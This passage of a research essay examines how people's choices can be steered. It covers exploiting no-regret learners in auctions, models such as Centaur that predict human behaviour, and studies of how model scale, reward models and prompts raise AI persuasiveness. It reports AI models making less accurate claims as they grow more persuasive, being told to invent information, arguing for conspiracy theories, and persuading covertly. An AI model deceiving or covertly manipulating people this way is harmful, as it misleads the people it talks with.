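Instead, the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate running total of the gains from buying at each of the three values. When the item is worth 50 cents, buying gains 50 cents a round in the first half and loses 50 cents a round in the second, so the total stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 25 cents, the total falls to zero after 200 rounds at the $1 price. The seller therefore sells in every round from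 601 to 800 and in about half of the rounds after that, and collects $400. By offering more bidding options, the seller can get close to $600, the items' full value to the buyer.

A better learning rule protects the buyer from this. The buyer would have done better in the 50-cent rounds by copying what they did in the 25-cent rounds, when they stopped buying earlier. Braverman and colleagues constructed a no-regret algorithm that checks for such gains, and proved that no seller can earn noticeably more from a buyer who uses it than by charging the best fixed price. A buyer can also limit the loss by never bidding more than the item is worth. The seller then can't collect the full $600, though a different auction still brings in $350.

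The trap also depends on a long memory, so someone who forgets quickly is harder to exploit through early generosity. For example, a buyer might follow the simple update rule with a learning rate of 0.2 and value buying at +50 cents after the free rounds. This buyer loses 50 cents on each overpriced purchase, and after four of them the estimate is below zero. A buyer who strictly follows these estimates would stop there, whereas the mean-based buyer makes about 150 such purchases.

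Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, designed an auction that extracts the full value from several mean-based buyers at once, so having more buyers does not remove the danger. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than they do. Even if each seller uses the stronger protection, a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. The sellers can prevent this by coordinating their algorithms, but the computation is believed to be intractable in general.

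A learner can also lose out by protecting itself from manipulation. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) notes that in some games both players gain when the learner uses a rule that can be manipulated. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which a learner facing a no-swap-regret opponent does at least as well, and sometimes better, with an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

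### Finding the best plan can be too hard

A steerer who knows exactly how someone learns must still work out the best sequence of moves. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies this problem for multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret learner that turns running totals into choices with the same exponential formula as the slot machine player. The paper constructs games in which planning the best moves means solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. It proves that no efficient program can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

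In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners, even when the steerer may randomise its moves. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are an exception. In these games, the steerer can come close to the best plan by choosing the best reply to the learner's current behaviour in every round.

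This is weak protection for people facing simple choices. The proofs concern the hardest games, in which the number of options can grow with the number of rounds. Even in those games, the unavoidable loss per round may be tiny. Assos and colleagues also point to efficient solutions for some games with two options per player and for learners with a short memory. A person choosing between a few products is probably closer to these easy cases. A steerer can also do harm without the best plan, since trial and error was enough for Dezfouli and colleagues' network to find effective tactics.

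### Do people learn like this?

The theory's limits on steering apply only to people who learn in the ways it assumes. Braverman and colleagues cite an analysis of advertisers on the search engine Bing, which found that their bids were mostly consistent with no-regret learning. That test was lenient, since the analysts didn't know what a click was worth to each advertiser and looked for any value that would make the bids fit.

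Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could run a stricter test because they had assigned each bidder a random value per click. They had 120 people bid for advertising positions in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. People could change their bids at any time. The researchers compared what people earned in the second half with what the best fixed bid would have earned.

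Regret fell as people gained experience, and the average loss in the second half was about 10 to 20% in each version of the auction. But people assigned the highest value lost less than 6% of what they could have earned, while those assigned the lowest lost more than 50%, mostly because they kept bidding too much. Since the values were assigned at random, the difference can't come from education or character. Nisan and Noti suspect that people with low values found it frustrating to keep ending up in the worst positions, and kept trying to win.

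In the auction format that search engines commonly use, a bidder could in principle beat the best fixed bid by varying their bids over time, but none of the 60 people who played it did. The players also didn't settle into an equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own bid. They changed their bids more often as time went on. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, argue that it is more plausible to assume people nearly minimise their regret, meaning how far they fall short of the best fixed bid, than to assume they reach equilibrium.

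But low regret doesn't show that someone is safe, since the learner in the three-column game had no regret and could still be exploited. Nisan and Noti's auction experiment compared people's results only with what fixed bids would have earned, so it doesn't measure their swap regret. People also don't fit the mean-based class well, because they forget, form habits and look for patterns. Software that learns on a person's behalf could use a no-swap-regret algorithm, but people are unlikely to follow one unaided. Even the ordinary no-regret assumption fails for those who lost more than half of their possible earnings, so the theoretical limits on what a steerer could gain from a good model of their mistakes don't apply to them.

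## Checking what large behavioural datasets add to prediction

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model for their two-button game on about 48,000 presses by 484 people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Large models trained on data of this kind predict choices better than most models that psychologists built by hand for particular tasks. In simple learning tasks the gain is smaller, and tiny models predict nearly as well as large ones. The best-known large model also poorly reproduces how people react when rewards change, which is what someone trying to steer them would most need to know.

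### The best any model could do

The noise ceiling is the limit on how well any model could predict people's choices, given their randomness. Suppose someone presses left with a probability of 0.7. A model does best by always guessing left, which is right 70% of the time. If it instead guesses left on a random 70% of trials, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). More data can't raise its accuracy above 70%, because the rest is chance.

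A steerer who plans many choices ahead needs accurate probabilities as well as good guesses, but a model's accuracy score measures only its guesses. If the chance of a left press is always 70%, a model that puts it at 60% and one that puts it at 70% will both guess left every time and be right 70% of the time. The loss that Dezfouli and colleagues used to train their network also reflects the probabilities. It averages 0.632 per press for the first model and 0.611 for the second, which is the lowest average any model can reach.

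The ceiling also depends on what data the model has. Suppose this person always presses left after a win but only 40% of the time after a loss, and wins and losses are equally common. They still press left 70% of the time overall. But a model that has the last outcome can predict left after a win and right after a loss, and it will be right 80% of the time, because part of what looked like noise was a reaction to that outcome.

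Researchers can estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy by asking people the same question twice. If a person picks one of two answers with probability 0.7, their two responses match 58% of the time, so researchers can calculate the ceiling from the rate of agreement. This is much harder in a learning game, because answering once changes what the person knows the second time. Researchers then have to rely mainly on indirect evidence. If far more flexible models barely improve on a simple one, the simple model is probably close to the ceiling.

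### What Centaur learned from ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, a language model adapted to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They first turned 160 experiments into written transcripts of the instructions, what each person saw, and what they chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices, about 220 times as many choices as Dezfouli and colleagues had for the two-button game.

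They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, by continuing its training on these transcripts. They left the original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. The loss counted only the human choices, so the model was not trained to write instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave a 64% chance to the choice a person actually made, and the specialised models gave it 57%. The table shows the same conversion for three harder tests.

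| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task, third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The third option turned Psych-101's choice between two slot machines into a choice among three. The specialised model did very badly on the three-machine task, but its settings had been fitted to the two-machine version. Refitting it to the new task would probably have helped, so the 38% mainly reflects poor transfer.

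These figures don't directly measure progress since 2020, and they probably overstate it. The team fitted each specialised model with the same settings for everybody, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. The 14 specialised models also didn't include neural networks trained on a single task, which Dezfouli and colleagues were already using in 2020.

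Centaur's lead varies a lot between tasks. The scores in *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the same work, imply that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a 74% chance in a two-option learning task, compared with 66% for the specialised model. In the horizon task, which tests when people explore, the specialised model did better, with 70% against Centaur's 67%. That specialised model was a version of the simple update rule, with added terms for repeating choices and for how often a person had already tried each option.

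### Does it follow the task or the person's habits?

Several critics suspect that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. Xie and Zhu traced much of its advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices (*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*). Centaur beat specialised models even when the input described no task, but it did worse than them on some other tasks when the choice history was missing.

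Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with three changes to the four tasks where it had done best: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices themselves, or replacing the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the task.

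Every change also made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so the model does use some of the information it is given about the task. Even without instructions, the transcript still shows what each choice earned, and a good model could infer much of the game from that. The instruction to answer "J" is a harsh test too, because the people in the transcript plainly never followed it, and ignoring it is therefore reasonable for a model trained to predict people.

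If people form habits, as Collins's reanalysis suggested, a good model should use their past choices to predict the next one. But a steerer controls the rewards rather than the habit. If someone presses left 50 times and then right 50 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 presses. It misses only the switch, which is the one press that would reveal what changes the person's mind.

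Namazova and colleagues tested for this weakness by letting Centaur play on its own, so that each of its choices fed into the next. In one game, the first option gave a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. People usually switch options within several trials. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the second option, and in some runs it kept choosing the first to the end. Llama without fine-tuning predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but adapted more naturally when it played alone. In this game, the models were predicting the choices of a simulated learner, so the comparison with people is indirect.

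Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and reached a more favourable view. In the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and it showed a similar tendency to try options about which it had little information. Namazova and colleagues examined the same task choice by choice and found that people usually explore first and then settle on the better option, but Centaur showed no comparable improvement over the game. A model can therefore match people's average earnings without reproducing how their choices change during a game.

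This matters because a steerer practises on its learner model. If the model keeps choosing an option after its rewards stop, the steerer will learn that it can stop rewarding the target early, even though real people would switch to another option.

For other purposes, simulated people may be good enough. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to supply 25 synthetic participants for each of 50 experiments, had AI agents build theories from the results, and found that such theories can carry over to human data. But these theories had to predict how often people pick each option of a pair, which is easier than predicting how their choices change when the rewards change.

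### Prediction without a mechanism

A second group of critics accepts that Centaur predicts well but denies that it explains anything. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nobody has tested the model severely and that it lacks basic limits of the human mind. They report that it behaved in wildly implausible ways when they gave it absurd instructions or made simple changes to an experiment.

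*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including that one. A steerer may not care, since Dezfouli and colleagues' network also worked without any theory, but a known mechanism gives some reason to expect a prediction to hold in an unfamiliar situation. Without one, the steerer has to test the model there.

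Critics also dispute that Centaur is general. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that it performs only one task, continuing a story about somebody taking part in an experiment. Their definition counts two tasks as different only if the model does them in different ways, so the argument would hold even if Centaur predicted everyone perfectly. The argument therefore matters more for theories of the mind than for steering.

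Later evidence suggests that Centaur's predictions carry over to new tasks. When Binz and colleagues tested it in 2026 on tasks outside its training data, fine-tuning still improved its predictions by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average. This result doesn't settle whether its predictions depend on the rewards in those tasks or mostly on the person's habits.

Behavioural data may also account for less of the gain than it seems. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models background information about the task with the spaceships and carpets, without training them on it. These models came close to Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Llama alone had done much worse than Centaur on that task, so the result seems to depend on the model and on how much background information it gets.

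### When small models do as well

In simple learning tasks, using a much larger model seems to improve prediction little. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with one to four units predicted choices about as well as larger networks did. Each unit is one number in the network's summary of what has happened so far. Dezfouli and colleagues used ten units.

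In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for such a limit in more than 1.2 million trials of the horizon task, completed by 1,392 people. In this task, the experimenter dictates a person's first four choices between two slot machines, and the person then makes either one or six free choices. When people have six free choices, trying the less promising machine can help them choose better later, and their first free choice becomes more variable. The researchers tested whether neural networks could find a hidden pattern in this extra variability.

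| Model | Accuracy, one free choice | Accuracy, first of six |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, same settings for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Neural networks, average | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Neural networks told who was playing, average | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Networks that had no information about who was playing were no more accurate than a model with a handful of settings. The gap between the two kinds of game remained in every version, including one that carried information over from earlier games. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of people's exploration really is random. No model can fully prove this, because something missing from the records, such as a passing thought, might explain some choices. But if the records contained an easily learned pattern, networks of such different designs would probably have found it.

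The networks did improve the predicted probabilities. When their input included who was playing, their loss was 31 to 39% lower than that of a model that treats each choice as a coin flip. The simple model's loss was 22% lower. The 31% came from a deliberately small network, which achieved more than half of the best network's improvement over the simple model.

Within the longer games, people became more predictable as they had fewer choices left. If the same happens in the two-button game, where people make 100 presses, a steerer's predictions will be least accurate at the start, when it is trying to create a first impression.

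Elsewhere, the ceiling is less clear. The Centaur preprint compares the model's performance with a standard estimate of the noise ceiling for two experiments in Psych-101, one on gambles and one on whether to wait for a larger payment. Centaur scored well above the estimate, which was possible only because the estimate treats every answer as independent, while Centaur's input included the person's earlier answers. When it had to predict each answer separately, it did no better than specialised models and reached only about half of the estimated ceiling, so at least some of its remaining error in that test was not noise.

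A large model can also help researchers find a better small one. In an experiment where people chose between two products rated by experts, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple model missed. People sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when most experts disagreed. When the team added this behaviour to the simple model, it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Someone trying to steer people might need the large model only once, to discover such a pattern.

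### How accuracy grows with data

A simple calculation shows why more data eventually brings little. Suppose a person would press left with a probability of 0.7 after one particular history of presses and rewards, and a model estimates this from *n* records of people with exactly that history. The typical error is:

*typical error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)*

With 84 records, the error is about 5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many records, and reducing it to 0.1 points, the error assumed in the earlier worst-case bound, takes about 210,000 records of that one history. But each press in the two-button game has four possible results, left or right and paid or unpaid, so ten presses can produce more than a million histories. No dataset covers them all, so a model has to treat similar histories alike. Its accuracy depends on whether it groups them correctly as well as on how many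 records it has.

Luo and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison at two dataset sizes. When they used only each person's first game, the simple model was right 88.1% of the time with one free choice and 76.7% with six, while the networks averaged 82.8% and 75.3%. With all the games, the networks did about as well as the simple model. The first-game figures are based on few choices, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, this is what we would expect if flexible models need a lot of data to match a good simple model and gain little more after that.

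Model size matters more for unfamiliar tasks. Binz and colleagues also trained Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It predicted behaviour well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in new ones. Scale may therefore help a steerer more in new situations than in familiar ones, as the comparison with RaCaS also suggested.

Other kinds of training can make a model worse at predicting people. Companies usually follow a language model's initial training with post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. In a 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues compared models from three openly available families before and after post-training. Post-training made the models worse at predicting human responses, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for those trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family,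 the drop for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

A likely reason is that post-training rewards correct answers, while people make systematic mistakes. Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest gaps. Someone trying to steer people can exploit these mistakes, so an assistant that predicts correct answers in their place would be a poor guide to how people behave.

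This offers little lasting protection. The same comparison found that models without post-training kept getting better at predicting people from one generation to the next. A company that owns such a model can use it directly, or fine-tune it on human choices as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur. Predictive power therefore grows partly through general progress in language models, even if nobody collects more behavioural data.

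### Copies of individuals

Personal details seem to improve predictions of someone's behaviour much less than a record of what they have done. People often try to make a language model imitate someone by first describing that person to it. Binz and colleagues described the people in Psych-201 by their age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The model read these details as a short interview before the transcript of the experiment. The effect on predictions of the person's responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. It was no larger in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

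Descriptions may still improve predictions for whole groups, as earlier studies found. The test also gave the model the person's previous choices in the same experiment, which may already provide most of the information that their age or education would add. A company could gather far more from years of messages or purchases than a short list of facts, so the result doesn't show that detailed records are useless.

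Luo and colleagues gave their networks a label that linked each person's games, but no description of the person. The label raised accuracy by 0.8 points in games with one free choice and by 2.8 points in games with six. Fitting the simple model to each person separately gave no consistent improvement. Past behaviour can therefore improve a model of an individual, but in this task it did so only slightly, and only when the model was flexible enough to use it.

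### Predicting people who are being steered

All of these scores come from people whom nobody was trying to steer, so covariate shift could make the models less accurate during steering. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new people, stories and tasks, but they didn't test it on reward schedules designed to steer or use it to steer anyone. The closest test to such schedules is Namazova and colleagues' swapped rewards, on which Centaur performed badly. The laboratory results with real people came from far smaller models.

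Researchers could run part of the missing test on existing data. The Choice Engineering Competition recorded thousands of people playing under schedules built to influence their choices. If these records are available and were not in Centaur's training data, researchers could use Centaur to predict each choice, then compare its loss with that for people playing under a neutral schedule. They could repeat the comparison with a four-unit network. If Centaur's loss were much higher under the schedules built to influence people, it would mean that Centaur had learned little from millions of ordinary choices about how people choose when they are being steered.

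Even a good score would show only that the model can predict how a steered person behaves, not that it can find better ways to steer them. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign volunteers to a schedule designed with the large model, one designed with a small model, or a neutral one. If the two designed schedules reached the same target share, more data of this kind would have added nothing to steering in that game, even if it had improved prediction elsewhere.

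## Checking whether persuasion grows with model size and training

The most direct evidence on how influence changes with scale comes from political conversations, where the model uses words and doesn't control any rewards. Language models with more initial training are somewhat more persuasive in these conversations. How a developer trains a model afterwards can affect its persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold difference in computing power.

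### Measuring a change of mind

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with an opinion and explained their view. They then chatted by text with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and afterwards participants rated the same opinion again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, and whether it received information about the person. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

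*persuasive effect = mean agreement after a persuasive conversation − mean agreement in the control group*

The researchers adjusted for people's initial ratings, which makes the estimate more precise. Unlike the two-button studies, these experiments have a neutral comparison, so the effect measures steerability, but of opinions rather than choices.

### What ten times the compute buys

The researchers measured scale by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. For the open models, their figures follow a simple formula:

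*compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments in the training data*

A tenfold increase in compute can come from a larger model, more text or both, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The text is also general writing, so the trend is weak evidence about the value of behavioural data. For companies' closed models, the researchers relied on outside estimates of compute. By these estimates, training the largest model, Grok-3, took about 64,000 times as much compute as training the smallest.

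Post-training differs from company to company, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers gave most of the open models identical training on 100,000 example conversations. They fitted one line to all the models, one to these open models, and one to the models that developers had post-trained themselves. The gains below are in points on the agreement scale, and the last two columns extend each line to a hundredfold increase.

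| Models | Ten times the compute | A hundred times | 95% interval for a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 | +3.2 | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| Open models with identical chat training | +1.83 | +3.7 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Developers' own post-trained models | +0.32 | +0.6 | −2.4 to 3.7 |

The lines are straight only on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by ten. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 1.59 points, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes a thousand times as much extra compute. The gain from each extra unit therefore shrinks fast, but persuasion can still rise steadily if developers keep multiplying compute. Doubling compute adds about half a point, so if developers quadrupled it every year, the predicted gain would be just under 1 point per year.

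A curve that could level off didn't predict the results significantly better than the straight line, so the data show no clear sign of a ceiling, although there must be one because agreement scores can't exceed 100.

The researchers believe that the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o are equal in scale and differ only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the trend line across all models, a gain that large would take about 160 times the compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that the difference exceeds the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute.

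However, the difference between the two versions is only slightly larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute, and that gain could plausibly be as high as 4.3 points. The open models with identical chat training are the cleanest test of scale, and the line fitted to them predicts a gain of 3.7 points, slightly more than the difference between the versions. The results suggest that post-training can increase persuasion about as much as that much extra compute, but they don't show that it clearly does more.

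Among the developers' own models, the researchers found no reliable trend with scale. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which had an estimated 5 times its compute, and 9.1 for Grok-3, which had an estimated 12 times. Outsiders therefore can't predict how persuasive a new commercial model will be from its compute alone. Scale may still help in the largest models, because differences in post-training could hide its effect.

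### Which data paid

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using records of earlier conversations in two ways. First, they continued a model's training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so that it would imitate them. Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations and the change of opinion that followed each. A reward model is a program that, in this case, predicts how far a reply will move the person, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

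They separately tested personalisation by giving the model information about each person. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. More complex versions added nine facts, such as age, education and political party, and also used them in training.

| Data | Use | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The most persuasive past conversations | Imitation, open models | +0.26, not significant |
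| Past conversations and their effects | Reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Past conversations and their effects | Reward model, developers' own models | +0.63 |
| Facts about the person | All methods of personalisation | +0.43 |

Much like the learner model that Dezfouli and colleagues used to place rewards, the reward model predicts how a person will respond to each thing the steerer could do. Imitation doesn't provide this comparison. A conversation may have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, and a model that copies it can't learn which other reply would have failed. The researchers working on the New York reminders also needed data on how students responded to a reminder.

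On the open models, data on what had persuaded other people thus increased persuasion about five times as much as facts about the person the model was talking to. On the developers' own models, the reward model had no effect in one experiment and added 0.8 points in another. The researchers suspect that it had little to choose from because these models draft very similar replies. On these models, the average gains from the reward model and from personal facts are too close to say which kind of data helps more.

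Personal facts may add little because people reveal much of what matters as they chat. Richer records might add more, as with the descriptions of people in Psych-201.

The reward model, a version of GPT-4o, chose among replies written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's announcement (2025) highlighted the finding that very small models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones, but this gain relied on a large model during the conversation. Imitation, which doesn't need one at that stage, brought no reliable gain.

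### More claims, fewer of them true

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared a basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, with seven that named particular strategies. The most effective, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The prompts to appeal to the person's moral values and to draw out their views before arguing both did worse than the basic prompt.

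With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, so something else about the information prompt could explain part of this association.

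Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. A fact-checking program, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the other prompts. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

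False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims starts to include weaker ones.

Accuracy matters more when few facts support the steerer's case. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less persuasive.

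Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what all these methods could achieve together. They used a program to pick the 500 conversations whose conditions were expected to be the most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. People who had initially disagreed moved by 26.5 points. Almost 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

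### Newer models against the extrapolation

All these models date from May 2025 or earlier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models between October 2025 and May 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. All six used the information prompt. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by 13.9 points on average.

The information prompt averaged 10.6 points in 2025, but that average included small open models. The newer GPT-4o is a fairer comparison. It reached 11.8 points across all prompts and scored even higher with the information prompt, which leaves a gap of about 2 points at most. The trend line for all models would predict a gap of that size from roughly 20 times the compute.

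This agreement with the line is weak evidence for it. The 2026 experiments covered only ten issues, which competitive debaters had picked as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and GPT-4o was again among the models in the average. The researchers also didn't plot persuasion against compute. Such differences between studies can affect results a great deal. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven earlier studies in which the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation explained most of the variation in results.

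Comparisons within one study avoid this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the 2026 experiments. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) places it and the older Opus 4.1 first, followed by a group that includes both GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4. The developer may therefore matter as much as the model's generation.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar order among developers. They ran two experiments in 2025 with 19,145 people, seven models and two American issues (the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants). In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on the model's side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures count people who changed sides, so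 they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In an earlier study in a similar setting, Claude 3.5 did about as well as campaign advertisements. On immigration, the newer models moved 20.3% of people, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video. This suggests that persuasiveness grew from one generation to the next, but not how much of the growth came from compute and how much from post-training.

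Their results also complicate the advice to pack a conversation with facts. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. If it also weakens GPT-5.4's effect, the 2026 experiments understate how persuasive that model can be. Chen and colleagues also found no link between a conversation's use of sources and numbers and its effect. Urging people to take a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, and the models may have made more of these appeals to people who were already changing their minds.

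The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues provides stronger evidence that volume matters. Its models averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the message length and writing speed of elite debaters, the number fell to about 12 and the persuasive effect dropped by 4.2 points. The restricted models were then only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

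A loss of 4.2 points for 25 claims is about 0.17 points per claim, just over half the 0.3 points found in 2025. The two studies differ in several ways, but the lower figure is what one would expect if the thirtieth claim persuades less than the fifth. If so, models would gain less and less from adding more claims.

### From messages to rewards

None of these experiments shows that a larger model would be better at steering people through rewards. Much of the gain in persuasion seems to come from giving people more information, and the program in the two-button game can't give them any. The units also differ, so a gain of 1.59 points in average agreement doesn't translate into 1.59 points of target share. Better predictions of people's choices might help a larger model time rewards, but tiny networks already do about as well as large ones in simple learning tasks.

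The reward model's success is more relevant, because rewards can be chosen by their predicted effect in the same way as replies. It suggests that someone who steers with rewards should gain more from records of how people responded to earlier reward schedules than from data on their age or politics. This is an argument by analogy, and testing it would require comparing the two kinds of data in a reward game experiment.

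Results for one kind of message can be a poor guide to another. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary use for eight weeks moved attitudes only about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did.

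## Testing the effect at higher stakes and in real settings

People who played the two-button game had only a few cents to lose by being steered. Very high pay does little to reduce most reasoning errors, so the effect may not disappear when more is at stake. People also respond to rewards in real settings, but anyone trying to steer them there controls less of what they experience, and many published effects turn out to be smaller when studied more closely.

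### A few cents at stake

Players in the Choice Engineering Competition received a fixed fee of 40 cents plus one cent for each reward they found. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared the earnings of people who played under RaCaS, their pattern-based program. Those who made 40 to 60% of their presses on the target found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. Being steered was therefore associated with earning about 3.4 cents less, or 5% of the roughly 65 cents that a typical player earned in total.

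Steering may not have caused all of that loss, because people who keep trying both buttons may also be better at finding rewards. Comparing the schedules is fairer, because people were randomly assigned to them. Under RaCaS, people found about 25.4 rewards on average, hardly more than the 25 they would have found by pressing at random. Under the competing schedules, people with lopsided choices averaged 28.6 rewards and those with even choices averaged 30.6, so the overall average was somewhere between the two. Playing under RaCaS instead of another schedule cost people about 3 to 5 cents.

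It's unclear how larger rewards would affect steering. Under the simple update rule, they could make it easier. With the settings used earlier, a left button worth 0.288 gets 81% of the next presses. If each payment counts twice as much, the button's value doubles to 0.576 and its share rises to 95%, so choices follow the steerer's rewards more closely. But people may judge a reward against what they are used to, so doubling every payment might change little. They may also check the other button more often when they have more to gain.

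Tiny stakes are realistic for some kinds of steering. Someone picking the next video to watch, for example, risks very little each time. A person who made 100 such choices a day and lost a total of 3.4 cents each day would lose about $12 a year.

### A month's income and the same mistakes

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether very high pay removes well-known errors of reasoning. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a bonus of $130 was more than the median participant's monthly income. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of another type for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The researchers randomly assigned the bonus amount for each session.

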